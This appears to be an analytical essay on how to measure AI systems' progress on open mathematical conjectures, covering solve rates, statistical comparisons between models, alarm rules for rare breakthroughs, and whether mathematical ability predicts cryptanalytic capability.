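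The expected number of solves is the number of attempts multiplied by the solve rate, so the count can grow when either one does. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* on 21 September that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. On 6 October it released 372 full or partial results, apparently from the same model. The reported count thus rose 37-fold in just over nine weeks, from 10 in August to 372. If the rumour about August is right, attempts rose eightfold, from 500 to about 4,000, while the share that produced a result rose less than fivefold, from 2% to 9.3%.

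In January, after GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve an Erdős problem in number theory, Terence Tao warned that positive results go viral while negative ones rarely get published, which skews people's idea of what AI can do, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, with the successes clustered among the easier problems. At those rates, attempts at 650 problems would still produce seven to thirteen solves, enough for several months of news coverage.

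Success rates look even higher in published papers. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, searched 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 for disclosed uses of AI. The papers in which AI had made a substantive contribution dealt with 717 named open problems, and their authors described 510 of these (71%) as fully resolved. This isn't a solve rate, because mathematicians seldom write a paper about a problem that they and their AI system failed to solve. For example, if 2% of attempts succeed, and every success but only one failure in 120 leads to a paper, successes will make up 71% of the published outcomes.

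### What a pool measures

A system's expected solve rate on a pool of conjectures is the average of its chances of solving each one. Astra's retries showed that these chances can differ enormously, so the rate doesn't predict the system's chance on any particular conjecture.

The precision of a solve rate depends mostly on the number of solves. With *s* solves at a rate *p*, the standard error is √((1 − *p*)/*s*) times the rate. That is about 70% of the rate for Astra's two Erdős solves, 14% for 44 solves in a pool of 492, and 7% for 147 solves in the same pool.

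Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted two pools of formal statements. The system keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps unproved. Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches using Lean's feedback, and can pass an unproved step to AlphaProof, a specialised search program. Other agents rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the better-ranked ones get more revisions. The search ends when a sketch has no unproved steps left.

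The first pool was the 353 statements about Erdős problems, of which the system settled nine. For the second, the team started from 2,649 open conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. They asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting but not famous and suited to automated proof, then had a Gemini-based agent translate them into Lean. They dropped eight for technical reasons, leaving 492.

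Adamczewski's test of general-purpose models used these 492 conjectures. The models had only a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining budget. The spending limit was $50 per conjecture, or $200 on a random subset of 100.

| Pool | System | Solved | Solve rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 | 2.5% | 0.8 points |
| 492 integer-sequence conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 | 8.9% | 1.3 points |
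| 492 integer-sequence conjectures | Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 108 | 22% | 1.9 points |
| 492 integer-sequence conjectures | GPT-5.5 | about 128 | 26% | 2.0 points |
| 492 integer-sequence conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | 30% | 2.1 points |
| Random 100 of the 492 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 43% | 5.0 points |
| Random 100 of the 492 | Claude Fable 5 | 44 | 44% | 5.0 points |

The counts are also slightly uncertain. Opus 4.8 would have scored 144 under a second proof checker, and Google DeepMind's repository contains only 38 of AlphaProof Nexus's 44 proofs. Neither discrepancy exceeds one standard error.

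### Which differences between models are real

Four systems attempted all 492 conjectures, so an evaluator can compare them in pairs. Only the conjectures that exactly one of the two systems solved help to distinguish them. If the first system solved *b* of these and the second solved *c*, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The two systems' total solve counts give *b* − *c*, but *b* + *c* also depends on how many conjectures both solved.

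If the conjectures are independent, some leads are unlikely to be due to chance, however many solves the two systems share. Opus 4.8 solved 103 more conjectures than AlphaProof Nexus and about 39 more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test values for these leads would be lowest if the two systems in each comparison had no solves in common, and even then they would be 7.5 and 2.4.

Opus 4.8 solved about 19 more conjectures than GPT-5.5, which is significant only if the two models solved at least 90 or so of the same ones. They probably did. Fable 5 solved 44 conjectures in the subset, and Opus 4.8 had solved 35 of those (80%) on a quarter of the budget. If Opus 4.8 also solved 80% of the conjectures that GPT-5.5 solved, they had 102 in common, and the value is 2.3. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from the same company, so they may overlap more than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ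 by one conjecture, which can't be significant whatever the overlap.

Adamczewski argues that the gap between Opus 4.8 and AlphaProof Nexus is evidence for simple software over elaborate software. But Opus 4.8 is about three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model may account for much of the gap. Adamczewski varied only the software on the subset, and neither a library of papers nor a more elaborate agent raised the scores. However, a test on 100 conjectures can easily miss a gain of five points.

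### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October release came from a much larger pool of about 4,000 problems. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that its repository of results includes statistics about the number of problems attempted.

The number of papers is no guide to the number of solves. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) explains that the 722 manuscripts form 372 sets, each of which can include a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs. As Leech and colleagues report, OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 234. If each set corresponds to one attempted problem, the solve rate is

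0.63 × 372 / 4,000 = 5.9%

The solve rate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points and a 95% interval of 5.1% to 6.6%. Rounding the number of attempted problems to "about 4,000" may add as much uncertainty, since a true number between 3,500 and 4,500 would put the rate between 5.2% and 6.7%.

An evaluator can detect fairly small improvements with a pool of this size. If a successor attempted another 4,000 problems of the same kind, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the solve rate from 5.9% to 7.5%.

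Faulty proofs also weaken the evidence from a solve rate less than the evidence from a single celebrated solve. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. If a tenth of the full solutions were wrong, the solve rate would fall only to 5.3%.

An evaluator might prefer to count only results that Lean has checked. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results. That is more than the 234 full solutions, so the 300 must include partial results or several results on the same problem, and dividing 300 by 4,000 would not give a solve rate. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

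OpenAI's announcement leaves out much of what an evaluator would need to interpret the rate. It doesn't name the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result, explain how OpenAI chose the 4,000, or give the number of attempts at each. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, but OpenAI could have run that prompt several times. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but the announcement gives no computing figure for the failures. Conditions also differed between problems, since Leech and colleagues note that the zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

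Without these details, the rate is hard to compare even with OpenAI's own earlier figures. Leech and colleagues recall a 45% success rate from a previous announcement, compared with 9.3% for all results in October. OpenAI had probably switched to a broader or harder selection of problems, since its models are unlikely to have become so much worse.

Some mathematicians would rather that OpenAI had not run the test. The company had consulted the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics. Early warning is a good reason to continue, because tests that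 begin only after a model's release lose part of the lead time. But outsiders can't check a solve rate if they have access to neither the model nor the list of problems.

### When one technique settles many conjectures

The standard errors above assume that the conjectures are independent, and many clearly aren't. Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 proved at least six integer-sequence conjectures by Peter Bala that are nearly the same statement about different sequences: for every prime *p* of at least 5, the terms numbered *np*ʳ and *np*ʳ⁻¹ differ by a multiple of *p*³ʳ. Several of the proofs rely on similar cancellations among sums of reciprocals, so a model that can find one has a good chance of finding others.

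One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed about 182 of the 492 conjectures (37%). If results on Sun's conjectures have a correlation of only 0.04, the figure Qiu found for programming tasks from the same code repository, and results on all the others are independent, the design effect for Sun's conjectures is 1 + 181 × 0.04 = 8.2. The pool then gives only as much information as 134 independent conjectures, and the standard error of Opus 4.8's score rises from 2.1 to 4.0 points. Opus 4.8's lead over AlphaProof Nexus would still be clear, but its lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash might not be.

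The results in OpenAI's release are connected more directly. One paper settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the release. Four other papers cite the zero-free strip result. Errors can also come in groups. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error.

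An evaluator can deal with this by treating each group of related conjectures as a unit. The integer-sequence pool has 127 proposers, so calculating a solve rate for each proposer's conjectures and then averaging those rates would reduce Sun's weight from 37% to less than 1%. To get a more realistic standard error, the evaluator can repeatedly resample whole groups with replacement and measure how much the average varies. Grouping by proposer is crude, because two people may pose versions of the same question. Once proofs exist, mathematicians can group the solved conjectures by the technique that settled them.

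A cluster of solves may also be useful as a warning. If a new technique settles sixty conjectures, the solve rate exaggerates how broadly the system has improved. But somebody may be able to extend that technique to a much harder problem, as Alpöge did with the argument against Siegel zeros. The evaluator should therefore report the cluster separately, as one advance that settled sixty conjectures, so that experts can judge whether the technique might extend to harder problems.

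### When the easy conjectures are gone

Removing solved conjectures leaves a harder pool, which can hide progress, just as it can when Epoch AI retires problems. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 conjectures, 300 are fairly easy and 700 are hard. In year one, a system has a 50% chance of solving each easy conjecture and a 1% chance of solving each hard one. In year two, a better system has chances of 70% and 2%. The table gives the expected results.

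| Test | Easy conjectures solved | Hard conjectures solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, whole pool | 150 of 300 | 7 of 700 | 15.7% |
| Year two, whole pool | 210 of 300 | 14 of 700 | 22.4% |
| Year two, unsolved conjectures only | 105 of 150 | 14 of 693 | 14.1% |

If the evaluator removes the solved conjectures, the solve rate falls slightly, although the system has improved at both levels.

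Keeping the pool fixed avoids this, but later models may learn the solutions from their training data. Epoch AI, for example, published the accepted proofs from its test online. Adamczewski suggests excluding every conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. If this removes all the conjectures Opus 4.8 solved, its old score on the rest is zero, which a newer model can only match or beat. The evaluator therefore has to run Opus 4.8 on those conjectures again, because it may solve some that it failed before.

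Another approach is to report the rate at each level and combine the levels with fixed weights, which statisticians call direct standardisation. In the invented pool, the weights are 30% and 70%. The year-two rates on the unsolved conjectures then give 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 2% = 22.4%, the same as the rate for the whole pool. In practice, the unsolved conjectures at each level will usually be somewhat harder than the solved ones, so the result will be too low.

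Dividing the pool at random before the first test is safer. An evaluator with 4,000 conjectures could divide them into eight blocks of 500 and open one block a year, testing both the old and the new systems on it. The blocks would be about equally hard at the start. At a solve rate near 10%, each would give about 50 solves and a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Other people will solve some conjectures in the unopened blocks, but the comparison stays fair if the evaluator removes those conjectures before testing.

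A pool can also grow, as with OpenConjecture, a dataset that the newsletter dlscience started with 890 conjectures from papers posted between 2 February and 17 March 2026, and planned to add to every week. A language model estimates how tractable each conjecture is. New conjectures protect against memorised solutions, but their difficulty may change over time. Jin and colleagues found that the share of mathematics papers disclosing some use of AI rose from 4.75% in March to 24% in August. As more mathematicians try their conjectures on an AI system before publishing them, the ones they publish as open will increasingly be those the system couldn't solve. The solve rate on new conjectures could then stay flat while AI systems improve quickly.

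### Neglected conjectures and famous ones

A high solve rate may come mostly from conjectures that hardly anyone has tried to prove. Gemini screened famous problems out of the integer-sequence pool. For 47% of the pool's conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

Some of the solves needed little mathematical insight. One conjecture was that a sequence matches another shown in a figure. The Lean translation defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate and cost $3. Human reviewers found no mistranslations among AlphaProof Nexus's 44 solves, but Adamczewski used the rest of the pool without further checks and expects it to contain some mistranslations. In another case, Sun had conjectured a bound in 2013, and a model disproved it by showing that it fails at *n* = 550,172. Because large computer searches can find counterexamples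 like this, evaluators should report proofs and disproofs separately. By Leech and colleagues' count, 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) are counterexamples.

A model's solve rate on neglected conjectures can be a poor guide to its rate on more important ones. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the 100 integer-sequence conjectures and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. With $300 per conjecture, neither solved any of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's Erdős test. At a 44% solve rate, a model would have solved about 30 of them.

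In OpenAI's October results, by contrast, the model solved a larger share of the problems that an AI ranked as important than of the rest, so neglected problems can't explain its overall success rate. A rising rate on obscure conjectures is still evidence of growing ability, even if it doesn't show how close a system is to solving famous ones.

An evaluator can learn more by pooling neglected and famous conjectures, attempting all of them under the same conditions, and reporting the solve rate by how much attention each has received. Adamczewski measured attention by counting citations to each sequence, but a famous sequence can have an obscure conjecture attached to it. For example, one conjecture in the pool concerns twin primes, which are among the most studied objects in number theory. The conjecture is a little-known statement about factorials, and a model proved it for $5. Citations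 to the conjecture itself would be a better measure.

Even in a pool with thousands of obscure conjectures, the solve rate for famous ones would still be imprecise because there are too few of them. A forecast for the famous ones would also need an estimate of how much harder they are than the obscure ones, as with sets sorted by difficulty.

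## How much warning the solves of 2025 and 2026 gave

Few people outside the AI companies had access to solve rates in 2025 and 2026, so most followed AI's progress on open problems through announcements of individual solves. The announcement dates let us work out when a careful reader could have raised an alarm and how soon the larger solves followed.

### From a retracted claim to 372 results

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted the post, as Nusca recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

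On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price posted an AI proof for Erdős problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that by 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and that nobody could find an earlier one. Later that month GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281, which Terence Tao thought was perhaps the clearest case yet of AI solving an open problem.

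In March, Barreto and Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are like graphs except that an edge can join any number of points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed the problem in 2019 and had tried several times to solve it. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution was the first AI solve that Epoch AI announced for its benchmark of open problems, but Epoch AI removed the problem on 31 July because it had decided that the problem had never been notable enough. On 5 March, it had already removed another problem that had an AI-generated solution, because no solution to that problem would have been publishable. A count of AI solves among the benchmark's current problems therefore omits both.

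The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Result | AI system | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2026 | Erdős problem 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes |
| March | Hypergraph problem | GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes |
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Unnamed OpenAI model | No |
| 19 July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Astra | No |
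| 6 October | 372 full or partial results | Unnamed OpenAI model | No |

The solves became more important as well as more frequent. Quanta Magazine calls the unit distance disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held that if a polynomial map passes a simple test based on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. Levent Alpöge presented an explicit three-dimensional counterexample that Claude had found. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom rated the August results above the unit distance disproof.

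Well-informed observers did not anticipate the larger results. In February, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* said AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". The unit distance disproof followed about three months later. On 1 September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon", and OpenAI released its 372 results 35 days later. Both assessments were consistent with the solves known at the time.

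### Why 17 solves can't be compared with a score of 2

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures had a solution. Astra's official score two months earlier was 2. The difference doesn't show that AI had become eight times better, because the 17 includes every conjecture with a solution, while the 2 is a single system's score.

The score of 2 comes from one model making a single $300 attempt at each conjecture. The total of 17 includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, with any budget and number of attempts. Astra produced five of these, counting its additional attempts, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems at once.

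A total like this can only grow, and it grows faster when more people try. Suppose ten systems each have an independent 3% chance of solving each conjecture. Together they would solve, on average, 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26% of the 68, or about 18, even if none of them is better than Astra was in August. Real systems tend to solve the same problems, so reaching 18 would take more than ten of them, but the total is still weak evidence of any one system's ability.

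A fair comparison would test a new model under the old conditions. The models that Epoch AI had tested by 29 October had no training data from after June 2026, so they could not have memorised any of the 17 solutions.

### Three ways to monitor rare events

Engineers and hospitals have long had to decide whether rare events, such as equipment failures or infections, are becoming more common. The standard methods assume that events occur independently at a constant average rate, so the number of events in any period follows a Poisson distribution. An alarm from one of these methods means the rate has probably risen.

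For very rare events, a monitor can chart the time between events. If events occur at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*), so an unusually short gap is evidence of a higher rate.

This method needs a normal rate, and the rule of three gives an upper limit for it. If AI produced no historically significant proof in the three years before May 2026, the rate was probably no higher than 3/3, or one a year. At that rate, 5% of gaps between proofs are shorter than 19 days, so a monitor who raises the alarm at every shorter gap can expect about one false alarm every 20 years.

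The unit distance and Jacobian disproofs were 60 days apart, which is too long to trigger the alarm. The ten August results, which count as one event because OpenAI released them together, came 13 days after the Jacobian disproof, so the alarm would have gone off on 1 August. That was six days before OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, 38 days before its Navier–Stokes solution and 66 days before the October release. But it would still have been hard to tell how fast solves would come, because two gaps that add up to 73 days are compatible with anything from about 1 to 28 events a year.

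The alarm date also depends on which solves count. If the monitor had counted every new AI solution to an Erdős problem, with the same normal rate, the alarm would have sounded in January. AI solved Problems 728 and 281 that month, and Google DeepMind published a paper with solutions to four more. With three events in one month, at least two must have been no more than 15 days apart. Both ways of counting would have seemed reasonable in advance, but their alarm dates are at least six months apart.

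For events common enough to count every month, a cumulative sum works better. In the 20 months up to August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's website went from open to solved, an average of 5.55 a month. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) gives the monthly counts since then. To watch for a doubling to 11.1, the monitor subtracts 8 from each month's count and adds the result to a running sum, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative.

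The monthly count of 8 comes from (11.1 − 5.55)/ln 2 and is equally likely under both rates. Each additional problem doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate, so if the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 8, the ratio is at least 2⁸ = 256. By a standard theorem, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 256 months, or about 21 years. In the table, the sum restarts from zero after each alarm.

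| Month | Problems marked resolved | Running sum | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 20 | Yes |
| November | 3 | 0 | |
| December | 21 | 13 | Yes |
| January 2026 | 28 | 20 | Yes |
| February | 8 | 0 | |
| March | 8 | 0 | |
| April | 22 | 14 | Yes |
| May | 19 | 11 | Yes |
| June | 3 | 0 | |
| July | 12 | 4 | |
| August | 5 | 1 | |
| September | 14 | 7 | |

The first alarm would have come seven months before the unit distance disproof, in the same month as Weil's retracted claim. Part of the reason for both the alarm and the claim was that Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, and Mark Sellke of OpenAI had used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to ten problems. The website marks a problem as solved even if the solution is decades old. AI had changed the rate, but mainly by searching the literature, so the alarm would have sounded even if AI had never gone on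 to prove anything new.

The rule would have given no warning from June to September, when AI produced its most important results so far. The easier problems were running out, and some people had stopped working on the rest. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, gave up on them once AI began solving them.

The counts also depend on when people update the database. By 17 October, nobody had marked any problem as resolved that month, although OpenAI had published its results on 6 October. People may also update several problems at once, which would make false alarms more common than the calculation suggests. A monitor who watched only the number of unresolved problems would have seen little change, from 640 in September 2025 to 645 in October 2026, because Bloom kept adding new ones.

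The third method is the sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to choose between two rates as early as possible. Suppose someone starts monitoring on 1 January 2026 to find out whether AI produces one historic proof a year or six, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the change. Each solve adds ln 6 = 1.8 to a score, and each year that passes subtracts 6 − 1 = 5. The alarm sounds if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.8. If the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.6, the test ends and the person monitoring concludes that the lower rate is correct.

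With no solves, the score would have reached −1.6 on 24 April, and monitoring would have ended 26 days before the unit distance disproof. A cumulative sum avoids this mistake because it can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't count against later solves.

### What changed before the unit distance disproof

Scores on problems sorted by difficulty rose first. The top score on FrontierMath's hardest tier had already reached 38% by March 2026.

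In February, OpenAI's internal model probably solved at least five of the ten First Proof problems, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI said at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. OpenAI could therefore see an AI system solving problems close to research level three months before it announced a historic proof.

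The hypergraph problem also provided a warning. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Epoch AI gave six other models four attempts each. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 succeeded twice each, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed every time. Together, the first three models succeeded in five of 12 attempts and the last three in none of 12 (*p* = 0.04).

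Epoch AI ran this comparison to find the first model able to solve the problem, but four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%. It chose the problem because a new model had just solved it, which biases the comparison towards newer models. Still, repeated attempts at a modest problem showed a difference between models two months before any AI solved a famous one.

The evidence from large pools is less clear. In January a Google DeepMind team used Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website and solved four (0.6%). In May the company's AlphaProof Nexus solved a higher share, 2.5%, but of a different pool made up of formal statements, some of which cover only a part or variant of a problem.

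Partial credit can't be tested as a warning signal for this period, because nobody seems to have graded failed attempts at the same open problems month after month. Epoch AI showed failed attempts on its website but stopped on 27 June.

### Hindsight and unreleased models

Anyone who designs an alarm rule now already knows when the solves happened. A 60-day limit between solves would have raised the alarm on 19 July, and a ten-day limit wouldn't have raised it on 1 August. The 19-day limit follows from a standard 5% error rate and a three-year baseline, but a monitor in 2025 could easily have chosen other figures. A proper test requires publishing the rule before the solves happen.

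An announcement also comes later than the ability it reveals. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, a day or so after OpenAI's August release, Alpöge said the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. If so, a public model could already solve about five of these problems, and nobody had noticed. Alpöge had an advantage, though, because OpenAI had already shown which problems AI could solve.

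Models may also fail because of how people prompt them. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they falsely presented the problem as easier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* suggests that the model behind the unit distance disproof may have been better mainly because it no longer needed such tricks. On this view, nobody knows which earlier model could have found the disproof with the right prompt. Tests without such prompting would have scored those models zero on an ability they may already have had.

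The public record became a worse guide to AI capability during 2026. Until May, most new results on Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom. Since then, most of the largest results have come from unreleased models, and outsiders learn of them when a company chooses to publish.

OpenAI's researchers could have given a better warning than the company's results did. On 1 August, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem. But thezvi also quotes him as saying that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could use far more computing power. Thirty-eight days later, the company announced its Navier–Stokes solution. Slashdot notes that it had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. A reader who attributed the earlier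 failures to the model's ability would have missed that the budget was the constraint.

### From conjectures to ciphers

An alarm based on mathematics is useful to a developer or government only if mathematical ability goes along with dangerous abilities. The best evidence that it does comes from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on two well-studied systems.

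HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, is a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could break the scheme by efficiently finding a certain symmetry in the lattice, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Claude found one after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

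The attack halves the effective key length. For HAWK-256, the small version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Recovering larger keys is still infeasible, and nobody uses HAWK in products yet.

The other system is AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer. Claude sped up the best attack on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need to see the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing, which is impossible in practice.

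The attack on HAWK is the strongest evidence for using mathematics as a proxy, because it itself solved an open mathematical question. Anthropic argues that the capabilities behind recent results on the Erdős problems and the Jacobian conjecture are also useful in cryptography. Both kinds of work require a model to search a large literature, keep trying for days and check its own ideas. Models also improved at both around the same time. According to Anthropic, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

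But many mathematical solves are of no use to an attacker. One of OpenAI's ten August results also concerns lattices, but it proves that a certain lattice problem is hard to solve even approximately. AI's ability also varies within mathematics. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't done anything interesting in category theory, so success on Erdős problems may not carry over even to other branches of mathematics.

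The order of events is a more serious objection for attacks on software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. Patricia Miller (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview*, dates this release to 7 April, 43 days before the unit distance disproof and 116 days before the alarm of 1 August. An evaluator who waited for a historic proof would have been warned only after the capability had arrived. Also, the flaws Claude had found in cryptographic software were programming errors, not weaknesses in the mathematics.

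Model rankings also differ between the two fields. Epoch AI's index puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering. Software engineering is only a rough proxy for hacking, but it is closer to hacking than number theory is.

An attack that can be run can also be quicker to check than a proof. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so an attacker would know at once that it works. A proof may need months of refereeing unless somebody formalises it. The AES attack is more like a proof, since Claude found it in a week but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. When an attack can be run, someone may therefore use an ability dangerously before mathematicians accept a solve that shows the same ability.

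For AI research, the link rests mostly on argument. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and solving an open problem doesn't test that. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right lemmas than to prove them. In the AES work, for example, Claude first insisted that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and later wanted to switch to a different cipher. An Anthropic researcher who wasn't an expert in cryptography kept it on the problem with a few short messages. The human contribution was judging that the problem deserved a billion tokens of work, and solve rates don't measure that judgement.

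Nobody seems to have published a study of whether scores on open conjectures predict scores on dangerous tasks. Such a study could use CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academic partners. According to the security company Aviatrix, it has 191 tasks, and the five models in the first test broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its first tier. Five models are too few for such a study, since even a correlation of 0.87 between their mathematics and cryptanalysis scores wouldn't be statistically significant.

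Comparing more models wouldn't be enough to show that mathematics scores help predict cryptanalysis scores. Newer models are better at almost everything, so most pairs of abilities will appear related when researchers compare old models with new ones. A better test would be to forecast a new model's cryptanalysis score from its predecessor's, then check whether adding the new model's mathematics score makes the forecast more accurate.

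For ciphers, at least, an evaluator doesn't need a proxy. The number of rounds gives a scale of difficulty, and the data and computation needed to break a given number of rounds can fall gradually. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps, while Claude's needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also has a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. The full versions of both ciphers remain unbroken, so a test that counted only full breaks would still give a score of zero.
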